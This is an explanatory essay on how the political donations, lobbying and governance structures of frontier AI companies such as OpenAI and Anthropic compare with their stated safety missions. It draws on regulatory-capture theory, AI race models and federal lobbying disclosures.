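# How frontier AI companies' politics fit their stated safety missions

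## What AI companies do in politics and what they say their mission is

Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Each has published a mission of some kind, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's AI division all promise in theirs to make AI benefit humanity. All five lobby the governments that are deciding how to regulate them.

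Anthropic and OpenAI's president funded groups on opposite sides of the 2026 US midterm elections. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, the news site NOTUS reported from the group's filing. When Leading the Future launched, Fortune (2025) described it as a $100 million network that would back AI-friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

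Both donors appeal to the public good. Gizmodo quotes Brockman telling WIRED that getting AI right and "making that benefit everyone" matters most. Anthropic (2026) wrote when it announced the first gift that AI companies have a responsibility to serve the public good, "not just their own interests".

Brockman's gift, though, was personal. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to any super PAC (a committee that may spend without limit on elections) and that it neither directs Leading the Future nor sees into its operations. The company did not mention that its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was among the people who advised on setting the group up, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Brockman has since told staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million,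 as Stan reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026).

Anthropic donated company money to Public First Action and wrote in its July announcement that the group may not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). But Axios (2026) noted that the group is tied to three super PACs that do back candidates. Receiving $40 million for public education may make it easier for the group to raise other money for elections.

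### The missions and their legal force

OpenAI set out its founding promises on safety in the OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, which commits the company to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Two of its commitments are unusual for any business. OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (a fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interest). It also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

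The mission wording in OpenAI's tax filings has changed more. Gioino (2026) compares the versions in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. In the filings for 2016 to 2019, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology". By 2022 its stated aim was AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, OpenAI dropped both the safety language and the phrase about financial return, leaving one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argues that it will now be hard to hold OpenAI's boards to account for safety.

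The deletion proves less than it first seems to. The shortened sentence is nearly word for word the one in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI did not invent it for its investors. The Delaware Department of Justice also still describes the nonprofit's mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of the technology in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

A later change may matter more. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the promise to stop competing or the sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity. The nearest equivalent is much looser than a promise to stand aside. Altman expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further.

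The reorganisation OpenAI completed in October 2025 gives its mission legal force. The original nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the equity when the deal closed, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%, but it appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time.

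The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured conditions before they agreed not to object. The directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions, not stockholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The California Attorney General (2025) also obtained annual public reports on progress toward the mission, and 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any change in it. The weak point is that the nonprofit's board is largely supervising itself. Every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, was also to sit on the board of the business, with one more due to leave that board within a year.

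Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation for longer, and its legal purpose has changed less. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared the versions and found that the 2021 purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later documents up to 2024 use "for the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Anthropic was still a public benefit corporation when it applied to sell shares to the public, and the name on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is Anthropic, PBC.

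Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard the mission, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, called Class F, for as long as enough of them stay. He also concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he said looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

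The other three companies have little beyond mission statements. Google DeepMind, the AI division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Before its 2023 merger with another Google research group, DeepMind said it aimed to solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity. Meta's corporate mission is about human connection and the technology that makes it possible, and does not mention risk. In a July 2025 letter, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, added the aim of "personal superintelligence" for everyone and acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

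Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the goal of understanding the true nature of the universe. He has argued that pursuing this goal is a route to safety because an AI curious about the universe would find humanity worth keeping. xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary business corporations. Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 share prospectus, but *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) points out that the motto was not binding.

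A public benefit charter is supposed to let directors refuse an offer that their duty to shareholders would otherwise force them to accept. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated this to Ortutay with the 2022 sale of Twitter. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong owner for a public forum, his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached that duty. Other experts Ortutay consulted stressed how much room the charter leaves a company to decide for itself whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit starts to cost money.

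The legal forms offer even less guidance on politics. Neither the California agreement nor Delaware's list of commitments mentions lobbying or political giving. A position on an AI safety bill is arguably a safety question, on which OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, but neither document settles this. A purpose as broad as the long-term benefit of humanity is also compatible with supporting or opposing almost any bill.

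### The channels of influence

Researchers call anything a company does to shape public policy "corporate political activity." *Corporate political strategy formulation* (Hillman and Hitt, 1999) sets out the standard classification, which has three strategies.

- **Information:** the company tells policymakers what it knows and wants. In March 2025 Lehane (2025) sent the White House science office OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan.
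- **Financial incentives:** the company or its people supply money that politicians need or fear. The Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future is an example.
- **Constituency building:** the company works on voters, who then work on politicians. Anthropic described its donations to Public First Action as a way to "raise the salience" of the AI policy debate.

Hillman and Hitt also distinguish between companies acting alone and acting collectively, and companies deal with politicians both issue by issue and through long relationships. In practice the strategies overlap. Anthropic's gift, for example, is money for persuading the public.

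Lobbying is the most familiar channel, in which employees or hired firms talk directly to lawmakers, their staff and officials, mostly in private. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 than ever before, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). Other ways of supplying information leave more of a record. Government agencies often invite written comments before they settle a rule or plan, and usually publish them. Companies also write letters on particular bills to the sponsor, a committee or the governor. A good letter is valuable evidence because it often lists the changes the company wants, clause by clause.

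An endorsement is simpler, since the company just announces that it supports a bill. Timing matters because an endorsement can help a bill pass while votes are still uncertain, but not after the governor has signed it.

Companies also act through trade associations, which member firms fund to lobby on behalf of a whole industry. A company can stay quiet about a bill, or even speak well of it, while an association it funds tries to defeat it. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* lists memberships among the channels the company uses.

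The rules for election money depend on the kind of organization that handles it. An ordinary political action committee, or PAC, can give limited amounts directly to candidates. Anthropic formed one in April 2026, and each employee can legally contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates, and it must report its donors.

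A 501(c)(4) is a nonprofit that may do political work without publicly naming its donors. Public First Action is one, and the public knows about the $40 million Anthropic gave it because Anthropic announced it. OpenAI doesn't give to PACs or 501(c)(4)s because it wants to keep control of its political spending, Lehane told CNN in a report carried by KION. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors have given such groups more than $180 million ahead of the midterms, a large sum for so few donors.

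Companies choose among these channels partly based on how far a bill has progressed. In a US state, a legislator introduces a bill, committees amend it, both chambers vote on it (Nebraska has only one), and the governor signs or vetoes it. Legislatures can override a veto but seldom do, so late in the process a company may need to persuade only the governor. In New York, the governor can also negotiate changes in exchange for signing a bill, even after both chambers have voted on it.

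Congress works much the same way, with the president in place of the governor, but 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end debate on most bills. Sponsors of a disputed measure therefore often try to attach it to a large bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. A president's executive order can direct federal agencies to oppose state laws but cannot repeal them.

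### Reading the record from outside

Public statements alone do little to show whether an AI company's politics fit its mission. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* concludes that AI companies can propose sweeping policies knowing that Congress will probably ignore them, "and still claim they warned Washington". The blogger jeanne-s makes a harsher charge, that OpenAI asks for regulation in general but resists each binding bill. The blogger argues that if a company is always waiting for a better rule, no evidence can count against its claim to want one.

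OpenAI's more recent positions do not fit that charge neatly. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports frontier safety measures in California, New York and Illinois, and praises their "enforceable accountability" for developers. But California and New York had already enacted theirs, and the same agenda favours preempting state laws on these risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. A company might take these positions because it sincerely wants safety rules, because it mainly wants a single predictable rulebook, or because it has accepted laws it failed to stop.

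Leading developers might also lobby to keep newcomers out, a possibility Vipra and Korinek (2023) raised early on in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*. A company doing that could loudly call for strict rules, and the result could still be regulatory capture, meaning policy that works against the public interest because of industry influence. When does a company's political activity advance safety regulation, and how could anyone outside the company tell?

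## Why a company might ask for regulation or oppose it

The simplest reason an AI company might ask for regulation is to protect the public. The standard economic argument for such rules is that if an AI system causes a disaster, much of the loss falls on people who neither built nor bought it, so the builder has too little reason to prevent it. Vipra and Korinek compare the problem to environmental damage. A law that makes every developer take more care reduces the problem, and a company that is sincere about its safety mission should support one even if the law somewhat hurts its business. It should also want the law to impose strong duties, and should tell lawmakers in private what it says in public.

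A sincere company can also oppose a bill, because it thinks the risks are small or the bill is badly drafted. An outsider therefore learns little about a company's motives from which side it took. The other explanations are based on commercial interest or competitive pressure, and several of them would lead to the same public statements.

### Rules that keep competitors out

The classic commercial explanation comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit", rather than mainly to protect the public. An industry can get four main things from the state: cash, control over who enters the market, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. New firms would enter the market to share any cash, so Stigler predicted that every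 industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines at the time, had not allowed a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned a lot of them and where rail hauls were long, because trucks threatened the railways less on long routes. Both patterns look like a contest between interest groups. But states with better highways also allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislators were worried about road damage. Together, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks. The results fit Stigler's theory without ruling out the one he was attacking.

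Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, but most people who use it about AI mean his version, in which established companies support strict rules, such as licences, to block newcomers. Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed, so a large company can bear it more easily. When Vipra and Korinek applied the idea to AI, the chief executives of Google and OpenAI had recently called for more regulation. OpenAI researchers had suggested restricting the use of large amounts of computing power, which would burden established companies less than newcomers, whatever the researchers intended.

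A company can profit from a rule it backs even if no competitor leaves the market. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a dominant company gains when a measure raises the price it can charge by more than it raises the company's own average cost. Suppose a new product standard adds $1 to the company's cost per unit, but adds so much to its competitors' costs that the market price rises by $3. The company makes $2 more on each unit it sells. In the extreme case, a mandatory standard shuts competitors out and costs its backer almost nothing. A single company can use this strategy against others in its own industry, so it does not need the industry to agree.

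In AI, for example, if a safety law cost every developer $10 million a year in testing, audits and paperwork, a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance. A company with revenue of $20 million would spend 50%, and might have to close or sell itself. A large company that wanted fewer competitors would therefore welcome the law despite its cost.

Now suppose the legislature exempts companies with revenue below $100 million. (Lawmakers have put revenue thresholds into real AI bills, including California's.)

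| Yearly revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.05% of revenue |
| $101 million | 9.9% of revenue | 9.9% of revenue |
| $20 million | 50% of revenue | nothing |

With the exemption, the small company pays nothing and the large one pays as much as before, so the entry-barrier prediction fails. A large company that supports this version must have another reason, because one that wanted to keep newcomers out should have lobbied against the exemption.

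Companies may still have some commercial motives. When a company's revenue passes $100 million, the law suddenly costs it about a tenth of that revenue, and Stigler expected industries to use regulation to slow the growth of new firms as well as to block them. The law could also affect competition among the large companies. If one already does most of the testing and another does none, the law costs the second company more. But at $10 million a year, the difference is too small to matter between companies with revenues in the billions.

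Even without the exemption, the large company might gain less than one would expect from the percentages. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) found that a rule raises prices when it increases the cost of producing additional units, or when it keeps out companies that would otherwise have entered. A flat $10 million cost doesn't rise with the number of customers a developer serves, so it helps the large company only if the small one leaves the market or never enters. Revenue may be a poor predictor of whether that happens, since a start-up with $20 million in revenue and $2 billion from investors can afford the cost.

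A large company's support for a bill also doesn't show that it deserves credit for an exemption in the bill, since small AI companies and their investors can lobby for exemptions too. Stigler noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest refiners only 3.8%.

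Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that the entry-barrier theory fits technology companies. He accepts that regulated firms often shape rules to suit themselves, but finds the technology industry "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". His evidence is that large technology companies have tended to exploit existing rules, as Amazon did with antitrust law. That evidence is about the past, and AI companies have called for new rules more openly than most. Ball also worries that lawyers, the healthcare industry, educators and media companies, which all stand to lose work to AI, could capture a central AI regulator and press it to slow AI down.

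### Campaigners and companies on the same side

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Bruce Yandle, 1983) describes what happens when moral and commercial interests support the same rule. Baptists lobby for laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, want the same laws because the closures remove their legal competition. The Baptists supply a reason that politicians can give in public for supporting the laws.

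Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, got this idea from his earlier work on a government council that reviewed proposed federal rules. When he joined the council in 1976, he expected companies to oppose costly rules, and he was surprised that some feared he would get rid of them.

In AI, the Baptists would be researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be developers who expect a safety law to hurt their competitors. Both groups would support the law in public. The commercial interest would show mostly in details such as who is exempt. A single company might contain both groups, with safety researchers who want the law to prevent a catastrophe and executives who expect it to hurt competitors.

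A law that bootleggers support can still be a good one. The Baptists may be right about the harm, and Salop and colleagues point out that a regulation can benefit consumers while raising some producers' profits. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make US banks safer, and their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. A bootlegger's support for a safety law is a reason to read the law's details closely, but the case for the law still depends on the harm it prevents.

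### Rules that companies weaken or block

Companies may also just want less regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, call it "corrosive capture" when organized firms make a rule less strict, or cheaper to comply with, than the legislature intended or the public interest requires. Preemption is one of their main examples. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, and officials under President George W. Bush later used preemption widely to deregulate.

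Later in the same book, Moss and Carpenter judge that industries now probably push to shrink regulation considerably more often than to expand it. A plausible reason is that companies can unite more easily behind deregulation, since lighter rules save every company in an industry money, while an entry barrier helps some and hurts others.

A company engaged in corrosive capture can weaken regulation without openly opposing it. It can support a bill in principle but ask for narrower definitions, later deadlines, smaller penalties or a safe harbor (a provision that treats a company as compliant if it meets set conditions). It can also call for a light federal law that overrides stricter state ones. But a sincere company might make some of the same requests, because a single national rulebook is easier to follow than fifty state ones and some deadlines are too short.

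Carpenter and Moss think deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because legislators regularly face voters. This matters for AI because many of the disputes have been over bills.

### When influence counts as capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The definition covers both rules that are too strict for newcomers and rules that are too weak for the public. The experts interviewed for the paper worried mostly about rules that were weak, missing or lopsided.

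A policy counts as capture only if companies influenced it and the public lost as a result. Suppose an engineer at an AI company explains to a legislator that nobody can run the test her bill requires, and she replaces it with a better one. The company influenced the law, but the public gained, so this is not capture. Wei and colleagues think some industry participation is desirable because companies have technical knowledge that regulators lack. Now suppose a legislature passes a law full of loopholes without hearing from any company. AI companies benefit from the law, but they did not cause it, so it is an ordinary policy failure rather than capture.

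Carpenter and Moss set a stricter test for alleging capture. The accuser should define the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. They think most accusations fail this test. For example, scholars have often quoted an 1892 letter as proof that the railways had captured the Interstate Commerce Commission. In it, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission could be made "of great use" to the railways. Carpenter and Moss argue that the letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railways to capture the commission.

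Carpenter and Moss call something capture only if the company knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest. Suppose a company with a safety mission sincerely believes that a weak law is best for the public, gets it passed, and turns out to be wrong. The public is left with a weak law, but Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture. Wei and colleagues put less weight on what the company knew, so the same case could arguably meet their definition.

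A more basic objection is that people disagree about what the public interest is. Suppose a bill would delay every new frontier model for six months of testing. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe would see the delay as a gain, while someone who expects the models to speed up cures for disease would see it as a loss. If a company persuaded the legislature to remove the delay, only the first person would call it capture, because the second would think the change served the public.

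Wei and colleagues concede that the public interest is often ill-defined. They list outcomes that researchers commonly treat as contrary to it, such as catastrophic accidents, financial crashes and monopolies, but the list doesn't help much when a bill would make one of these less likely and another more likely. Carpenter and Moss say the public interest could mean what democratic majorities repeatedly choose, or what a calculation of economic welfare recommends. They leave the choice of standard to whoever alleges capture, but ask that person to defend it and state it clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong. This requirement doesn't settle the disagreement about AI, but it does stop people from calling any outcome they dislike "capture".

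They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under "weak capture", special interests have made a regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under "strong capture", the public would be better off scrapping it or starting again. So evidence that companies weakened an AI law is not necessarily a reason to repeal it.

People with something to gain also make accusations of capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. A company that expects to lose from a rule can attack it by claiming that its competitors wrote it. Carpenter and Moss observe that casual claims of capture often come with a demand to abolish the regulation, which would suit the companies it covers. An accuser with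 an interest can still be right, so it makes sense to ask for the same evidence as from anyone else.

The worry about regulatory capture in AI is still reasonable. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make capture more likely, and AI meets all of them: the technology changes quickly, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

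### Why a race changes what a company wants

Competition can lead a company to support regulation or oppose it, even if its values stay the same. The table shows two hypothetical AI companies that must each decide whether to hold back for safety or rush ahead. The first number in each pair is what company A gets, and the second is what company B gets.

| | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
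| **A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by holding back. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by holding back. A does better by rushing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore rush and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company can't escape it by holding back alone, because it would then get 0, the worst result in the table.

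A binding rule does help. Suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any company that rushes. A company that rushes while the other holds back now gets 2 rather than 4, and if both rush, each gets minus 1. Both companies do better by holding back, and each gets 3. Any fine above 1 would work. A safety-minded company therefore doesn't contradict itself by racing while it asks for a law to stop the race. Neither does a company that cares only about profit, if its profits follow the same pattern.

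If company B is in another country, where the law doesn't apply, A must hold back while B keeps rushing. A then gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get with no law, so it opposes a rule it would support if B were a domestic competitor. A should still want an international agreement that binds both companies, but such agreements are hard to enforce. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists several obstacles: no global authority can make countries comply, developers can train models in secret, and it may be unclear which capabilities are dangerous until they exist.

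The foreign-rival argument is much stronger against some rules than others. A long pause would put A behind, but a reporting duty that costs 0.05% of its revenue would hardly slow it. A country can also apply its rules to every company that sells there, including foreign developers. Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023 that rivalry with China had given technology companies another "rhetorical tool" for lobbying. A company can use this tool against a rule that it dislikes for other reasons.

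Researchers have built more detailed models of AI races. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by cutting back on safety. If the teams know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own, each one settles on a safety level of

s = μ / (e × n)

where 1 is full safety and also the maximum. Here n is the number of teams, e is how much each team minds losing to another, and μ is how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose half of full safety and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

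Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce the danger by making agreements, building trust or merging. If fewer developers would be safer, that is also a reason to keep new ones out, which would benefit established companies. A company could therefore cite this model out of concern for safety or to limit competition.

Companies may sometimes hold back without any law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if either company gets too far ahead of it, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, or stable outcome, of the kind the paper mainly studies. At intermediate levels, the companies might either race or hold back, depending on what each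 expects of the other. At high levels, holding back is stable but racing is not. A company that calls the danger grave and also claims that competition forces it to race therefore needs to explain how both can be true, at least if its competitors see the same danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that holding back is harder to sustain when companies can hide their most capable AI models until release, because a company can build a lead before its competitor notices. A company that wants to slow down therefore has a reason to support disclosure rules. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about capabilities could make a race more dangerous. In their model, though, teams choose a safety level once, while the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model can watch each other and respond.

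A company might also face what game theorists call Deadlock rather than a dilemma. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 points a round if both act unsafely and only 1 if both act safely, so neither has a short-term reason to want a rule. Only the risk of disaster, which builds up over the whole game, can make safety worthwhile. Two players who always act safely can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so safety is the better choice once the risk passes about 13%. A company that believed the risk was lower would have no reason to want a binding rule.

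### Five tests of a company's position

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh recount that the heads of several competing companies supported him, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. His words alone cannot settle that argument, so five tests compare what companies say with other evidence.

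The **cost test** is whether a position costs the company something, and more than it costs rivals. It helps separate sincere support from entry barriers and raising rivals' costs, which both predict that a company will favour rules that hurt others more. In the worked example, the large company's support for the law without an exemption would fail this test, and its support for the version with one would pass. But a law may be cheap for a company because the company already takes safety seriously. Salop and colleagues also show that a law that raises a producer's costs can leave it better off if prices rise enough. They warn that ruling out a commercial scheme does not prove a public-spirited motive. A company might support a law that gives it no advantage over competitors because it wants a good reputation or fears a stricter law later.

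The **consistency test** is whether a company says the same thing in public, in private and in every jurisdiction. A company that welcomes regulation at a Senate hearing and then privately asks for exemptions fails the test, and the likely explanation is corrosive capture. Race dynamics make the test harder to apply. A company might oppose a state law that binds it alone but support a national law that also binds its competitors, in both cases because it doesn't want to fall behind them. Observers can check whether it gives that reason in both places, and whether it supports the wider law when somebody proposes one. A company that openly opposes every safety law everywhere would also pass, so passing doesn't prove good motives. Outsiders also usually learn about private lobbying only when a letter or an email becomes public.

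The **amendment test** is whether the changes a company requests would make a bill's duties stronger or weaker. The main evidence is the company's letters on the bill. This test is the most direct way to tell sincere support from corrosive capture, but it takes some judgement. Suppose a bill requires companies to report every safety incident within 24 hours, and a company asks for 72 hours and only serious incidents. The duty becomes weaker on paper, yet the regulator might get fewer and more useful reports. A request for a stronger duty can also be self-serving if the company already meets it and its competitors don't. Some requests are opening bids, and the company expects to get less.

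The **ally test** checks whether the trade associations, political committees and executives tied to a company push for what the company says it wants. Yandle's theory supports checking allies because a company with a commercial interest may prefer to have someone more sympathetic make its case. The test can also distinguish sincere support from corrosive capture when a company leaves its trade association to do the opposing. But it can wrongly implicate a company, because trade associations speak for many members who disagree, and an executive such as OpenAI's Greg Brockman may give his own money for his own reasons. In Yandle's theory, the Baptists can be sincere even though the bootleggers agree with them. How much weight to give an ally's position depends on how much control the company has over the ally and whether it objects in public when they disagree.

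The **outcome test** is whether the final rule was stronger or weaker than it would have been without the company's involvement. Only this test addresses what companies did to the law, so a charge of capture depends on it. It is the hardest to apply, because nobody can observe the law that would have passed if the company had stayed out. Drafts, amendments and the timing of votes are better evidence than who benefited. Carpenter and Moss quote a warning from the economist Roger Noll that working backwards from who benefited is almost certain to find a culprit, because every regulation leaves somebody better off. The test measures a rule's strength, which is not the same as its benefit to the public. A company that weakens a bill enough for the governor to sign it may leave the public better protected than one that holds out for a stronger bill that the governor vetoes.

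## What federal lobbying reports show and leave out

Companies lobby mostly in private, but the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires those that employ lobbyists in Washington to report some of this activity publicly every quarter. Journalists quote the spending totals each time, often as a measure of the AI industry's influence.

In each quarterly report, a company gives its total lobbying spending and picks codes for the general subjects it lobbied on, such as DEF for defence. Under each code it describes the specific issues, including bill numbers where practicable. It also lists the houses of Congress and federal agencies its lobbyists contacted, and names those lobbyists and any senior government posts they used to hold. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, giving its income from that client instead of its spending.

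Companies estimate their lobbying spending and round it to the nearest $10,000. They also choose one of three accounting methods, one using the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition of lobbying and two using definitions from the tax code. Two companies that did the same work could therefore report different amounts.

The biggest omission is that the form has no field for whether the company supported or opposed a bill. It also doesn't record which officials the lobbyists met, what changes they requested, or how much the company spent on each issue. A company could file the same report whether it lobbied to strengthen a safety bill or to weaken it, so the reports alone cannot show whether a company passes the amendment test or the consistency test.

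### Two reports compared

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025, and Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers the second quarter of 2026.

| | OpenAI, Q4 2025 | Anthropic, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $890,000 | $1.97 million |
| Subject codes | 3 | 7 |
| Numbered bills | none | 12 |
| Contacted | House, Senate, White House, Commerce, Labor | House, Senate, White House, Commerce, Treasury |
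| Lobbyists | 4 | 7 |
| For or against | no such field | no such field |

OpenAI describes its lobbying very briefly. Its whole entry under the computer industry code is "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The science and technology entry is the same except that privacy replaces copyright. OpenAI also files under a separate copyright code, where it lists two of its four lobbyists and reports contacting only Congress.

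OpenAI's lobbying reports suggest that it discussed copyright with Congress and that at least one of its lobbyists contacted the Department of Labor. The reason for the Labor contact is unclear because OpenAI lists it under the science code, and the description there doesn't mention jobs. The term "artificial intelligence" could cover a request to pass a federal safety law, to block one, or neither.

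Outside firms sometimes give more detail. ProPublica's *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists four bills that one firm worked on for OpenAI, including the CREATE AI Act of 2023, sponsored by Senator Martin Heinrich. One of the lobbyists on that work used to be Heinrich's senior policy adviser. But the page doesn't show what OpenAI wanted done with the bills.

Anthropic's report is far more specific. It lists twelve bills by number, including the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act (which Anthropic links to export controls), the KIDS Act, two bills on military AI and one on AI's effect on jobs. It also lists a Commerce Department rule on chip exports and the annual defence bill.

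The report still doesn't show what Anthropic asked for. For the Chip Security Act, it lists only "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". Another entry, "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards", could describe lobbying either for or against Congress overriding state AI laws. The text under the computer and science codes is identical, so readers can't tell how much of the $1.97 million went to lobbying on chips, children or weapons.

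Anthropic's report for the first quarter of 2026 listed three issue codes, three numbered bills, and no contacts outside Congress and the White House. Its second-quarter report added the Commerce and Treasury departments. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Commerce imposed export controls on the company in June, so the contact with Commerce is unsurprising. But the form doesn't give dates, so the lobbying may have begun before the controls. The number of bills quadrupled between the two reports while spending rose by only 26%, which suggests that the length of the list is a poor guide to effort.

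The first-quarter report also gives the backgrounds of three new lobbyists. One was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025, and another was deputy chief of staff to a House member until January 2026. Anthropic was hiring people with recent contacts in Washington, as companies that lobby usually do.

The list of bills is most useful as a guide for searching other sources. An outsider can look for a letter, endorsement or testimony from Anthropic on each bill it named. If a company lobbied on a bill for months and never took a public position, that would be worth investigating under the consistency test, though it wouldn't prove anything. Outsiders can't do this search with OpenAI's report, which makes the company harder to check but isn't evidence that it lobbied against safety rules.

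### Spending since 2023

Axios (2025) reported that OpenAI began lobbying in 2023 and spent $260,000 that year and $1.7 million in 2024. Anthropic also first registered to lobby in 2023, and Axios (2023) put its third-quarter spending at $50,000 or more. The amounts in Anthropic's filings, as republished on the site Legilist, total $720,000 for 2024 and $3.13 million for 2025.

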